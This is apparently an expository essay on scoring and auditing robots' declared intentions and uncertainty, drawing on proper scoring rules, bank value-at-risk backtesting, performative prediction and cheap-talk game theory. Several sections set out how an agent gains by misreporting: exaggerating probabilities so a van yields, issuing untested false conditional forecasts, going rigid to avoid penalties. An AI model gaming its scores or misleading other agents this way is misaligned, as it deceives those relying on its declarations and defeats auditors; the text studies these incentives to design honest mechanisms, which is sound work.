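A robot may also declare a full probability distribution for its entry time, so that each receiver can work out the window it needs. The continuous ranked probability score grades such a declaration. For every moment *y*, it takes the declared probability *F*(*y*) that the robot will have entered by then and computes the squared gap from what happened. It then adds up the gaps over all moments:

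$$\int \big(F(y) - \mathbf{1}\{y \ge T\}\big)^2\,dy .$$

The score is in seconds, and for a declaration of a single instant it equals the absolute difference between the declared and actual times. Suppose the robot declares a normal distribution centred on second 45 and enters at second 53. It scores 6.9 if it declared a standard deviation of 2 seconds, 5.4 if it declared 5 seconds, and 8 if it declared "second 45 exactly". If it had entered at second 45, those declarations would have scored 0.5, 1.2 and 0 respectively. Lower scores are better, so a more confident declaration scores better when it is accurate.

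The energy score extends this to places on a map and to whole paths. In its simplest form it is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert X - x\rVert - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X - X'\rVert,$$

where *x* is where the robot went, and *X* and *X′* are independent draws from the declared distribution. The first term is the average distance between the declaration and the outcome. The other term gives credit for spread that the robot admitted to. An auditor can estimate both from a few hundred sample paths, without a formula for the distribution.

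The score works well for the undecided robot from earlier, which will be either at the crossing (60%) or 8 metres to the left (40%). If it declares both places with those weights, it scores 1.28 metres when it goes straight and 2.88 when it turns left. If it declares only its average position, 3.2 metres to the left, it scores 3.2 and 4.8. Declaring both places gives a lower, and so better, score whichever way the robot goes.

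Scores like these can rank two robots only if both faced the same situations. A robot on a quiet street will outscore a better-calibrated one outside a railway station. Weather forecasters adjust for this with a skill score, which measures improvement over a simple reference forecast such as the historical average. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For the Brier skill score, at least, the gain from misreporting approaches zero as forecasts accumulate, so the problem matters mainly for short records.

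### Testing a claimed coverage level

A score can rank robots, but an operator may also need to decide whether a robot's claim is false. Suppose a robot claims 95% coverage and misses 10 of 100 windows. If the claim is true and the misses are independent, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 5, and the probability of 10 or more is about 2.8%, so 10 misses are fairly strong evidence against the claim.

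Passing the same test is weak evidence that a robot's claimed coverage is accurate. A robot with a true coverage of 90% misses twice as often as it claimed, but it will still have fewer than 10 misses in 100 about 45% of the time.

Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed a test that also flags robots with too few misses. (Kupiec was writing about banks.) For *n* declarations with *m* misses and a claimed miss rate α, it compares α with the observed rate α̂ = *m*/*n*:

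$$2\ln\!\left[\left(\frac{1-\hat\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{n-m}\left(\frac{\hat\alpha}{\alpha}\right)^{m}\right].$$

The result is zero when the observed and claimed miss rates match, and it grows as they move apart. An auditor who is willing to reject about one accurate claim in twenty rejects a claim when the result exceeds 3.84. Against a 95% claim, 10 misses in 100 give 4.13, so the auditor would reject it. A single miss in 100 gives 4.95, so the auditor would reject that robot's claim too, because its windows are wider than a 95% claim implies.

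High coverage levels take a long time to check. Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, reports Kupiec's figures for a bank that claims a 1% miss rate but has a true rate of 3%. A year of daily data gives only a 65% chance of detecting the understatement, and two years give roughly 90%. A robot that crosses 50 junctions a day would collect as many observations in about a week, but they would all come from one week's weather and the same tyre condition.

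Both tests consider only how many misses there are, and not when they occur. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, argued that correct average coverage is not enough, because a miss should also be no more likely after another miss. The simplest check sorts crossings by what happened on the crossing before. Here is an invented record for a robot that claims 95%:

| Previous crossing | Next one missed | Next one inside the window | Share missed |
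|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Inside the window | 5 | 185 | 2.6% |

The robot missed 10 windows in 200, as claimed. But after a miss, it missed the next window about half the time. Perhaps it rained on two afternoons and the robot didn't widen its windows. Receivers could protect themselves by ignoring its declarations for a while after any miss, and the robot could do better by widening its windows.

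This check compares only neighbouring crossings, so it can overlook slower patterns. Campbell describes a later test that uses the time between misses. If misses are independent, the wait for the next one should not depend on how long ago the last one was.

Auditors also need to be careful about what they count as an observation. A robot that declares its position for each of the next ten seconds makes ten declarations per trip, but one pushchair can spoil all ten. A hundred declarations from ten trips are closer to ten observations than to a hundred, and a binomial test that ignores this will reject too many honest robots. (Declarations that a robot revises on the way raise a related problem, which comes up with changes of plan.)

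### Banks and their declared loss limits

Banks have made declarations of this kind for decades. Each day a bank with a large trading business states its value-at-risk, a loss that it expects to exceed on only 1% of days. Regulators use the figure to decide how much capital the bank must hold, so a lower figure saves it money. They then compare the declared limits with the bank's results. The current rules are in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international standards for bank regulation. Over 250 trading days, an accurate bank should exceed its limit 2.5 times on average. The rules sort banks into zones by the number of these exceptions:

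| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Capital multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 |
| Amber | 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 |

In the red zone, the regulator may also forbid the bank to use its own model.

The amber zone exists because no single cut-off keeps both wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances low. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the error rates. If regulators rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would reject 10.8% of accurate models and accept 12.8% of those whose true coverage is 97%. If they raised the cut-off to seven, they would reject only 1.4% of accurate models but accept 37.5% of those with 97% coverage.

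Some of the detailed rules would carry over well to robots. A day with missing data counts as an exception, so a bank gains nothing by losing its records. A bank must also document and explain every exception. It counts exceptions once against its actual result and once against the result it would have had if it had kept the previous day's positions, and the larger count applies. The equivalent for a robot would be to replay each trip in simulation with the declared plan held fixed. If the robot missed its declared bounds on the street but not in the replay, that would suggest it departed from its plan. A miss in both would suggest a problem with its error model.

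The zones depend only on the number of exceptions. This rule would work badly for agents, because it treats a bank that exceeds its limit by a dollar the same as one that exceeds it by a billion. The interval score avoids this by adding a penalty proportional to how far the outcome falls outside the declared bounds.

The zones also penalise only excess exceptions, which gives banks a reason to declare limits that are too high. In *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, Perignon, Deng and Wang (2008) examined 7,354 trading days at Canada's six largest commercial banks. They expected 74 exceptions and found two. They estimate that the banks overstated their risk by between 19% and 79%. Fear of a higher multiplier can't fully explain this, because under the rules of the time, going from the green zone to the red zone raised a bank's multiplier by a third, from 3 to 4, while a bank that overstated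 its risk by half raised its own capital requirement by half. The causes they suggest include extreme caution and banks underestimating how far gains in one business offset losses in another.

Other banks did the opposite when capital was scarce. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) studied large banks in the United States, Europe and Canada from 2002 to 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions per quarter, close to the 0.63 that an accurate 99% limit implies, but the average was 0.09 in 2002–2006 and 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007–2009. The limits were too cautious before the crisis and far too low during it, and the two errors nearly cancelled out in the overall average.

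Falling markets explain part of this, but Begley and colleagues argue that incentives mattered too. When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, even after controlling for differences between banks and shocks common to all of them. Banks just inside the amber zone went on to have almost five times as many exceptions as banks just inside the green zone. The quality of a bank's model is unlikely to change abruptly between four exceptions and five, but the bank's incentives do change, because once it is in the amber zone it has less to lose from another exception. A fleet operator who suspends robots after a fixed number of misses should similarly expect robots close to the limit to declare very wide windows and robots already past it to take less care.

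### Calibration by situation

A robot's average can mislead in the same way. Suppose it declares 1,000 windows at 90% and misses 100. On 950 of these trips nobody was near the junction, and it missed 75 windows, or about 8%. On the other 50 a van was waiting to turn, and it missed 25. Its average is perfect, yet half its declarations failed in the only cases where another agent needed them. (The same problem arises when regulators count conformance over a drone's whole flight.)

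*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) describes proofs that, without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee 90% coverage in every individual situation unless its intervals are infinitely wide on average. An auditor can therefore look for situations where coverage falls short, but can't rule them out completely.

The usual approach is to split the record into groups, such as wet and dry or van and no van, and count the misses in each. This works when the auditor knows which groups matter and each has plenty of data. Fifty crossings with 90% bounds should produce 5 misses, give or take about 2, so 25 misses would stand out, but 8 could easily be chance. Splitting by weather, hour, crowding and type of vehicle could leave only a handful of crossings in each group.

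Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, propose an alternative in which the auditor trains a program to predict, from the circumstances of each trip, whether the outcome will fall inside the envelope. The auditor then uses a proper score to compare the program's predictions, on trips it was not trained on, with a constant prediction of 90%. If coverage is 90% in every situation, no predictions can score better than the constant on average, so if the program reliably does, coverage must differ from 90% in some situations. In the van example, always predicting 90% gives a mean squared error of 0.090, and taking account of whether a van is waiting reduces it to 0.082.

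Braun and colleagues tested this on artificial data with eight recorded features, only one of which affected the uncertainty. The intervals had 90% coverage overall, but coverage in a typical situation was off by about 10 percentage points. Using 1,500 cases, the new method estimated this gap at 9.1 points. The standard group-based measure estimated it at 1.6 points, close to the 1.4 points it gave for intervals with correct coverage in every situation. The new method can also separate situations with too much coverage from those with too little. This matters to a van because an overly cautious robot wastes the van's time and an overconfident one may hit it.

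The estimate is a lower bound, so a result near zero doesn't prove that coverage is even. If the robot's log doesn't record whether a van was waiting, no program can detect from that log how a waiting van affects coverage. Operators should record whatever could plausibly make a conflict more likely, and test the conflicts separately even when they are rare.

### What a score reveals about honesty

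Suppose an honest robot misses one window in ten and a robot that exaggerates misses four in ten. Each miss then multiplies the odds that a robot is exaggerating rather than honest by four, and each hit multiplies them by two thirds. Four misses in ten crossings multiply the odds by about 22.

Even a long record cannot distinguish a lie from a poor model, and a proper score penalises both equally. The score gives the robot a reason to declare its bounds honestly, but it does not detect dishonesty.

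The penalty can also be too small to deter exaggeration. In the Brier example, a robot that believed 60% and declared 90% raised its expected penalty by 0.18. If the exaggeration makes another agent wait, and the robot values getting through sooner more than avoiding those 0.18 points, it does better by exaggerating. Whoever sets the penalty has to know roughly how much the robot could gain this way.

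To judge a particular declaration, an auditor needs the stored record of the robot's model. If the model's 5% and 95% points were seconds 38 and 57 and the robot declared seconds 40–50 at 90%, the declaration was dishonest, regardless of when the robot actually entered.

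## Why scoring changes when the agent controls the outcome

The theory of proper scoring rules depends on forecasters being unable to influence the events they predict, as weather forecasters can't make it rain. John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956: "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event", where the principal is whoever pays for the forecast. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij quote this passage in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) and note that most later work makes the same assumption.

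A robot that declares its own crossing can affect the outcome in two ways, which breaks the assumption that a forecaster has no influence on it. First, the robot chooses whether to cross, so it can act to suit its declaration. This can distort what it does even when its declarations are honest. Second, the declaration can change what other agents do. For example, a van that hears "90%" may hold back, which clears the robot's path. This second effect is worse because it can make a dishonest declaration score better than an honest one.

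### Acting to suit the declaration

Suppose the robot can reach its customer by route A or route B. It has to declare now how likely it is to take A, but it will find out which route is better only at the last corner. It expects A to be better with probability *q*. If B proves better, switching from A to B gains the robot *g*, in whatever units its operator uses for time and money. An auditor applies a quadratic penalty of λ(*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the declared probability, *x* is 1 if the robot takes A and 0 if it takes B, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

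The robot could declare *q* and then take whichever route proves better. It would pay λ(1 − *q*)² when it takes A and λ*q*² when it takes B, which averages

$$\lambda\left[q(1-q)^2+(1-q)q^2\right]=\lambda q(1-q).$$

In return it would collect *g* on a share 1 − *q* of its trips. Alternatively, it could declare 100% and always take A. It would then pay no penalty and never collect *g*. Rigidity is better for the robot when (1 − *q*)*g* is less than λ*q*(1 − *q*), which simplifies to

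$$g<\lambda q .$$

With *q* = 0.7 and λ = 10, the robot prefers always taking route A if switching to B would gain it less than 7. If the gain is 6, staying flexible earns an average of 1.8 per trip but incurs an average penalty of 2.1, so the robot takes route A even on days when it can see that B is better.

A robot that announces a 0% or 100% chance of taking route A, and acts accordingly, has told the truth, but the penalty has changed its behaviour. Switching to another strictly proper scoring rule would not remove the incentive towards certainty, because under any such rule the honest declaration with the best expected score is 0% or 100%. The quadratic penalty scores these two equally, while a rule that treats the two routes differently may favour only one of them.

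The robot also needs an incentive to act as declared once it reaches the corner. If it has declared 70% and B proves better, the penalty is 4.9 for switching and 0.9 for staying on A, so it switches only if *g* is above 4. If it has declared 100%, the penalty is 10 for switching and zero for staying. In the table, a declaration "holds up" if the robot would then act in a way that makes the probability correct.

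| Gain from switching | Does "70%" hold up? | Does "100%" hold up? | Best for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | No | Yes | 100% |
| 4 to 7 | Yes | Yes | 100% |
| 7 to 10 | Yes | Yes | 70% |
| Above 10 | Yes | No | 70% |

*Predicting Own Action* (Oka, Todo and colleagues, 2014) calls a declaration self-fulfilling if the agent then acts as it declared. The paper proves that if the reward is a strictly proper score, the agent's best declaration is always self-fulfilling, provided the agent is right about the chances of outside events. The proof holds the agent's plan of action fixed and varies only the declaration. The plan fixes the true probabilities, and a strictly proper score is highest when the declaration matches them, so the best declaration for any plan is the honest one. The paper also proves the converse, that if the score is not strictly proper, some agent's best declaration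 is not self-fulfilling.

The main example is a worker paid to photograph a place by day or by night. She expects sun with probability 70%, cloud with 20% and rain with 10%. Working by day is worth 10 to her in sun, 5 in cloud and 0 in rain, while working by night is worth 0, 5 and 8. She might plan to toss a coin if it is cloudy and declare an 80% chance of working by day. But with a maximum reward of 5, that declaration earns her 4.85 for working by day and 1.21 for working by night, so if it is cloudy she will work by day instead of tossing the coin. Her best declaration is 90%, and she works by night only if it rains.

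When Oka and colleagues double the maximum reward to 10, the worker declares 100% and works by day even in the rain. She loses 8 on rainy days as a result, or 0.8 on average. Her behavior changes at a maximum reward of about 8.5. They prove that this kind of loss cannot exceed the maximum reward, so a small maximum reward can cause only a small loss.

Oka and colleagues also simulated agents with four to eight possible actions. Finding the best declaration can take a very long search, so they tried a shortcut. The agent makes a declaration, works out how it would then act, declares that instead, and repeats until nothing changes. The shortcut took about two rounds on average and always achieved more than 92% of the best possible result. It also tends to keep the agent closer to its original plans. In the route example with a gain of 6, a robot that started from 70% would stop there and stay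 flexible, whereas a full search would make it rigid.

In another simulation, the agents faced a situation they had not foreseen. Higher rewards made them more likely to choose an action they had declared possible, but also led them to declare fewer actions possible.

### When predictability is worth paying for

Rigidity can be what receivers need. Oka and colleagues give the example of an electricity supplier that keeps expensive reserves because it cannot predict what its customers will do. If a small payment makes the customers stick to a declared pattern of use, the supplier can save more on reserves than it pays out.

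The robot that gains 6 by switching loses 1.8 per trip if it is rigid. If the van and other receivers lose more than 1.8 from not knowing its route, the group is better off with a rigid robot. If nobody is nearby, the 1.8 is wasted. The robot compares the 1.8 with its own expected penalty of 2.1, so it makes the right choice for the group only if that penalty roughly matches the loss its uncertainty causes others. One fixed λ for every street and hour will not produce that match. An operator could set λ high where other agents are waiting and close to zero on an empty pavement. The operator should also exempt emergency manoeuvres, since a robot that loses 10 points for leaving its declared route has a reason to stay on it when it should swerve.

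Declared times have the same problem. A robot that could enter the junction at any moment between seconds 40 and 50 can declare "second 50 exactly" and wait at the kerb until then. The interval score rewards this because the window has no width and the robot never misses it. The van gets a precise time, but the robot loses 5 seconds on average.

An agent can also cause harm to improve its score. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, point out that a market that pays for predicting terrorist attacks could encourage terrorism, and that a company's internal market on whether a product will launch could encourage sabotage. They study what they call principal-aligned mechanisms, which avoid these incentives.

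Suppose the robot declares a 20% chance of delivering a parcel on time and then finds that it can. Under a quadratic penalty with a weight of 1, it loses 0.64 points if it delivers on time and 0.04 if it doesn't, so it does better by being late. One solution is to add a bonus of 1 point for every on-time delivery, whatever the robot declared. It then gains 0.36 points by delivering on time and loses 0.04 by being late. Because the bonus doesn't depend on the declaration, the robot still does best by declaring honestly.

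These bonuses can become expensive. Shi and colleagues show that with *n* agents, a principal-aligned mechanism can cost the principal on the order of *n* times as much as one that ignores the problem. This is presumably because any agent might do the damage, so each needs a stake in the good outcome.

### When the declaration moves the outcome

A performative prediction is a forecast that influences the outcome it predicts. The proof by Oka and colleagues varies the robot's declaration while keeping the true probabilities fixed. It therefore does not cover the case where a van reacts to the declaration, because changing the declaration then changes the probabilities too.

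Let *f*(*p*) be the robot's true probability of entering within its window after it declares *p*. A declaration is a fixed point if *f*(*p*) = *p*, meaning it is still accurate after everyone has reacted to it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses fixed points as its standard of honesty. If *f* has no jumps, there is at least one fixed point. If moving the declaration by one percentage point always moves the true probability by less than one, there is exactly one. There can also be several. In the paper's example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, readers decide whether to withdraw their money, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate.

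Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, studies a simple case in which the declaration pulls the true probability towards itself. Suppose the robot has a 70% chance of making its window if it declares 70%, and a share α of any exaggeration comes true because vans hold back:

$$f(p)=0.7+\alpha(p-0.7).$$

The only honest declaration is 70%. The robot does best under a quadratic penalty by declaring the following:

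| Influence α | Best declaration | True probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 72.5% | 70.3% |
| 0.2 | 76.7% | 71.3% |
| 0.3 | 85% | 74.5% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 82% |

A small exaggeration barely increases the robot's penalty for inaccuracy, because that penalty grows with the square of the error. But it also makes the crossing a little more certain, and more certain events carry lower penalties. If the robot's chance of crossing were 30%, it would understate that chance for the same reason. At 50%, it has no reason to overstate or understate it.

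The forecasters in these models care only about their score, but the robot also gets across sooner when the van waits, so it has another reason to exaggerate.

Chan then adds audits. The chance of being caught rises with the distance between the declared probability and the true one, and an expert who is caught pays a fine. With the quadratic score, the best declaration becomes

$$p+\frac{\alpha(2p-1)}{2-4\alpha+k},$$

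capped at 0% and 100%, where *p* is now the true probability and *k* measures how severe the audits are. With α = 0.2 and *k* = 10, the robot would declare 70.7% instead of 76.7%. Heavier audits bring it closer still, but never exactly to 70%. Chan proves that this is true of every strictly proper score and any fine, unless the true probability is 0%, 50% or 100%. The chance of being caught is negligible for very small lies, while the benefit of lying starts at once.

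Paying the expert a flat fee and keeping the audits does work in Chan's model. The declaration then affects only the chance of a fine, which is lowest when the expert tells the truth. This would also suit a robot that chooses its own route, because it would lose nothing by declaring an honest 70% and could switch routes freely. An auditor could check the declaration against the stored record of the robot's model. But a flat fee gives the robot no reason to improve that model or to make its declarations sharper. Chan also notes that the audits assume some knowledge of the true probability, and that it is unclear how to impose a fine on an algorithm.

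Whether a dishonest forecast is too high or too low depends on how others react to it. In Chan's other model, confident forecasts undermine themselves, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because victory looks certain. Experts who believe the probability is above 50% then understate it. An auditor who does not know how vans react therefore cannot correct their declarations by lowering them all.

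### Can a better score restore honesty?

Oesterheld and colleagues show that every strictly proper score has this problem. For each score, there are situations in which only one declaration is honest and another has a higher expected score, even when the world dampens the influence of what the forecaster says. They also show that if the reaction *f* is drawn at random from a reasonably smooth distribution, the declaration with the best expected score is almost never honest, setting aside declarations of 0% or 100%.

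They do find that, with a quadratic score and two outcomes, the gap between the declared and true probabilities is at most the strength of the influence times the distance of the declaration from 50%. In the table above, an influence of 0.3 and a declaration of 85% allow a gap of up to 0.3 × 35 = 10.5 points, which is the gap shown. High-confidence declarations, which are the most useful to a van, therefore allow the largest errors.

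For yes-or-no outcomes, a designer who knows an upper limit on the influence can choose a score that makes the error as small as desired, but the score will penalize equal mistakes very unequally. If the influence is at most 0.5 and the error must stay within one percentage point, the score that Oesterheld and colleagues construct penalizes a small mistake near 67% about 65 times as heavily as the same mistake near 50%. They prove that any score with such a guarantee has this defect. A robot trained on it would learn to be much more careful in some parts of the scale than in others.

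With three or more outcomes, no score can eliminate error entirely. When the influence is weak, the smallest error a score can guarantee is roughly proportional to the influence. This limit already applies to a robot that declares probabilities for going straight, turning left and waiting, because it has three possible outcomes.

The simulated errors were often large. Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random reactions with five possible outcomes and completed the calculation for 948 of them. The average distance between the best forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, which corresponds to an error of about 7 percentage points in each of two outcomes. In a quarter of cases, the distance was above 0.138. The simulations used simple linear reactions, so these figures are weak evidence of how large the errors would be at a real junction.

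The negative results also apply to forecasts of one's own act. A robot whose plan is settled, and which affects the outcome only by making the van wait, is in the same position as the forecasters in these papers, so no proper score can guarantee honesty from declarers in general. The positive result for two outcomes does not apply so easily, because it needs a limit on how sharply the outcome responds to the declaration. In the route example with a gain of 6, the robot's own response to the penalty makes its probability of taking A jump from 70% to 100% as its declaration passes 80%.

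Another approach is to stop the robot from choosing its declarations for their effect. It could declare the success rate in its recent record and update that figure as new results come in. With an influence of 0.2, a robot that starts by declaring 90% would succeed in 74% of its windows. It would then declare 74%, succeed in 70.8%, and soon settle at 70%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several learning procedures of this kind lead to fixed points, as do prediction markets in which each trader is small. The repeated recalibration of safety margins described earlier works in a similar way. If there are several fixed points, where the robot starts determines which one it reaches.

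### Declaring for each reaction separately

Sometimes no declaration can be accurate. Suppose a cyclist rushes ahead and blocks the robot whenever it declares more than a 50% chance of crossing in its window, and otherwise lets it through. The true chance of crossing is then 0% after any declaration above 50% and 100% after any other. Boeken and colleagues describe the same problem in epidemics, where a forecast of many infections leads a government to impose the measures that prevent them.

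Their remedy is a conditional forecast. The robot could declare "0% if the cyclist goes first, 100% if the cyclist hangs back", and both parts would be true whatever the cyclist does. This works if the condition captures the declaration's whole effect on the outcome. If the declaration also makes pedestrians step back from the kerb, conditioning on the cyclist is not enough. Boeken and colleagues prove that, when we know only which things influence which, this requirement is necessary and sufficient for an accurate forecast to exist in every case.

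The remedy only partly works when an agent forecasts its own action. The penalty gives the robot a reason to act as it declared, which influences the robot directly, not through the cyclist or the van. To remove this influence, the robot would also have to condition its forecast on its own choice, but "if I choose to cross, I will probably cross" would give the van very little information about whether the robot will cross.

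Conditional forecasts also create an opportunity to lie. Suppose the robot has a 90% chance of making its window if the van waits and a 50% chance if the van goes first. If the robot forecasts honestly, its average quadratic penalty is 0.09 when the van waits and 0.25 when the van goes first. It can gain by announcing "90% if you wait, 5% if you go first", which may persuade the van to wait. The robot is then scored only on the 90%, which is accurate, and the false 5% is never tested. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a traffic forecaster who falsely predicts a jam on a road that is hard to forecast, so that drivers take one that is easy to forecast. They prove that no ordinary score that rewards accuracy can prevent such manipulation in general.

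One proposed fix is to reward the forecaster according to how well things turn out for whoever relies on the forecast, with a small bonus for accuracy. The forecaster then has no reason to steer them towards a worse option. In traffic, someone would have to measure how well the van did and credit the robot for it.

Their other repair changes what the score charges for. The average quadratic penalty has two parts:

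$$(\text{declared}-\text{actual})^2+\text{actual}\times(1-\text{actual}).$$

The average penalty is the sum of two parts, one for the error in the declaration and one for the unpredictability of the event. Suppose the robot declares a 90% chance of making its window on each of 50 crossings where the van waited, and makes it on 40. Its average penalty is 0.17, of which 0.01 comes from the error and 0.16 from unpredictability. An auditor can estimate the error part from repeated outcomes and penalize only that part. The robot then gains nothing by manipulating the van to make the outcome more predictable.

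This would also remove the pressure towards rigidity, because the flexible robot's penalty of λ*q*(1 − *q*) was entirely for unpredictability. A robot that declares 70% and takes route A on 70% of its trips would have no penalty on average. The operator therefore has to decide which behavior to encourage. Penalizing only errors in the declared probability encourages honesty and leaves the robot free to switch routes, while an ordinary proper score also pushes it to be predictable. The auditor needs at least two comparable crossings under each condition, and in practice many more, so the method suits fleets better than single encounters.

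*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a different solution, in which several forecasters compete in a zero-sum game. That removes their incentive to influence the decision. Such a competition is harder to arrange for declarations of intent, because the other forecasters would need to know the robot's plans about as well as it does.

### Can an agent give odds on its own choice?

All of this assumes that an agent can have a probability for its own action, which some philosophers deny. Liu and Price ask, in terms that closely fit the robot, whether an agent can believe it is 70% probable that she will do A while she is choosing whether to do it.

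*Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz, 2002) distinguishes two versions of the claim that deliberation rules out self-prediction. The weak version holds that a deliberating agent cannot assign 0% or 100% to any of its options. The strong version, which Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi defend, holds that it cannot assign them any probabilities at all. Both versions concern only the choice being made now. Levi allows an agent to have probabilities for choices it will face later, and outside observers can assign any probabilities they like.

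Spohn's argument relies on the idea that the odds at which someone would bet reveal their probability. A person who would buy or sell a ticket for 90 that pays 200 if it rains gives rain a 45% probability. Suppose the robot can bet on its own crossing, and turning left is worth 5 more to it than crossing. If a ticket costs 10 and pays 20 when it crosses, the robot should buy the ticket and cross, because the net gain of 10 is more than 5. If the ticket costs 2 and pays 4, the robot should refuse it and turn left, because the net gain is only 2. The odds are the same, but the robot chooses differently because only the size of the net gain matters. So no betting odds can represent the robot's probability of crossing.

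A penalty on a declaration is a bet on one's own act, and it behaves as Spohn's argument implies. The robot that gains 6 by switching routes declares 70% if λ is 1 and 100% if λ is 10, even though the roads are the same and only the size of the bet differs.

Spohn and Levi also argue that an agent deciding what to do has no use for probabilities of its own choices, because it decides by comparing what its options lead to. *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi's reply to Rabinowicz, requires that every option remain a serious possibility while the agent deliberates. By that standard, a robot that is certain it will take route A is no longer deliberating.

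James Joyce, Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek disagree with Spohn, and *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) names Joyce and Hájek as the main opponents. Rabinowicz grants the link between probabilities and bets for the sake of argument, but argues that it may be looser than Spohn needs. A probability could exist without showing up in every bet, particularly a bet that affects the action being bet on. Rabinowicz also asks why the probability would disappear at the time of choice. An agent may have good evidence at noon about what it will choose at one o'clock, and it still has that evidence at one o'clock.

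Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, adds several objections. People who are deliberating are uncertain about what they will do, and probability is the best theory of uncertainty. They can also compare how likely their options are. A diner still choosing a wine can judge that red wine is more likely than red wine followed by port, and that both are more likely than a shot of petrol. Finally, the probabilities of actions are connected to the probabilities of other events. If Hájek's wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq on holiday, then having no probability for going means having none for her worrying. Likewise, if the robot's battery level on arrival depends on whether it turns left, having no probability for the turn means having none for the battery level. This last objection seems to me the most damaging for anyone designing a planner, because a planner needs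 those further probabilities.

 

Rabinowicz also describes a compromise that suits software well. The mind may have one module that forms beliefs and another that makes choices. The choice module may have to work without predictions of its own choices, while the belief module keeps those predictions. In a robot, the planner can compare routes without using an estimate of which it will pick, and a separate program can supply the 70% for the declaration from the planner's past choices in similar situations.

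*Prediction and Decision (2026)* uses an example to show why prediction and decision differ even when they agree. Neuroscientists implant a chip in a volunteer's brain and say that the chip will send the volunteer for a walk at lunchtime. The volunteer can predict the walk without having decided to take it. Likewise, a robot whose operator is about to steer it by remote control can forecast its crossing but has no plan of its own to declare.

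How the dispute affects a stated "90%" depends on the source of the uncertainty. If the robot has decided to cross, the remaining 10% covers slow motors, crowds and recalls by the operator. The robot isn't choosing between these, so even Spohn and Levi could accept the figure. The 70% in the route example is also fairly safe from their objection, because it starts as the probability that route A will prove better. The robot will choose at the corner by the rule "take the better route", so this also becomes its probability of taking A.

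The hard case is a robot that must declare while its planner is still weighing the options. Its "60% straight on, 40% left" is best read as an outside estimate of how planners like its own tend to choose, and the robot should calibrate it on past choices like any other forecast. The calibration holds only for the penalty under which the robot made those choices. If an operator raises λ from 1 to 10, the robot may choose differently, and a van that relies on last month's frequencies would then misjudge it.

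## When an unenforced announcement can be believed

The penalties discussed so far need someone to check whether the robot does what it announced and penalize it if it doesn't. At many junctions, no one does this. The robot broadcasts "I will cross", the van hears it, and no one penalizes the robot if it then does something else. This is called cheap talk. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that such messages can still be useful. Talk doesn't change anyone's payoff directly, but the listener's reaction does, and if a misled van would do something that also hurts the robot, the robot has no reason to mislead it.

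The van could still ignore everything it hears. If it did, the robot might as well broadcast noise, and the van would then be right to ignore it. Every cheap-talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium like this one. (In an equilibrium, no player gains by changing only its own strategy.) Farrell and Rabin think babbling is an absurd prediction for players who share a language and have no reason to lie. People start from the ordinary meaning of a message and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

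### Two tests for an announced plan

For an announced plan, that question leads to two tests:

- The announcement is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the receiver believed it.
- It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the receiver to believe it when it is true, and not when it is false.

Suppose the robot and the van reach the junction at the same time. Each would like to go first, but both would rather take turns than collide or wait for each other. The robot's payoff comes first in each cell.

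| | Van turns | Van waits |
|---|---|---|
| Robot crosses | −10, −10 | 3, 1 |
| Robot waits | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

"I will cross" passes both tests. If the van believes it, the van waits, and the robot then prefers crossing (3) to waiting (0). If the robot really planned to wait, it would want the van to turn, so it would not want the van to expect a crossing. "I will wait" passes as well. The van can therefore believe either message, and whoever speaks first can claim the 3. (Drone traffic systems have had to decide whether the first to file should get priority.)

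If both announce "I will cross" at once, neither knows who will cross. Agranov's survey of experiments, *Communication in Games*, describes a similar conflict in which two people want to choose the same option but disagree about which. Pairs coordinated 48% of the time without messages, 95% when one randomly chosen player could announce an intention, and only 55% when both could. The speaker may also keep most of the benefit. In groups of three that needed one volunteer for a costly task, the player allowed to speak usually announced that they would not volunteer, which prompted one of the others to do so.

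"I will cross" becomes less credible if we change the table so that both players get 2 when both wait, perhaps because each can use the pause to check its surroundings. A robot that plans to wait now prefers the van to wait too, so it wants the van to expect it to cross even when it won't. The announcement is still self-committing but no longer self-signalling. The changed game is Chicken, and in an experiment that Agranov reviews, one-way messages raised coordination in it only from 48% to 53%.

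In a prisoner's dilemma, an announcement of cooperation fails both tests. Suppose two delivery firms' robots maintain a shared map, and each can survey its streets carefully or carelessly. The payoffs are Farrell and Rabin's:

| | Other is careful | Other is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Robot is careful | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| Robot is careless | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

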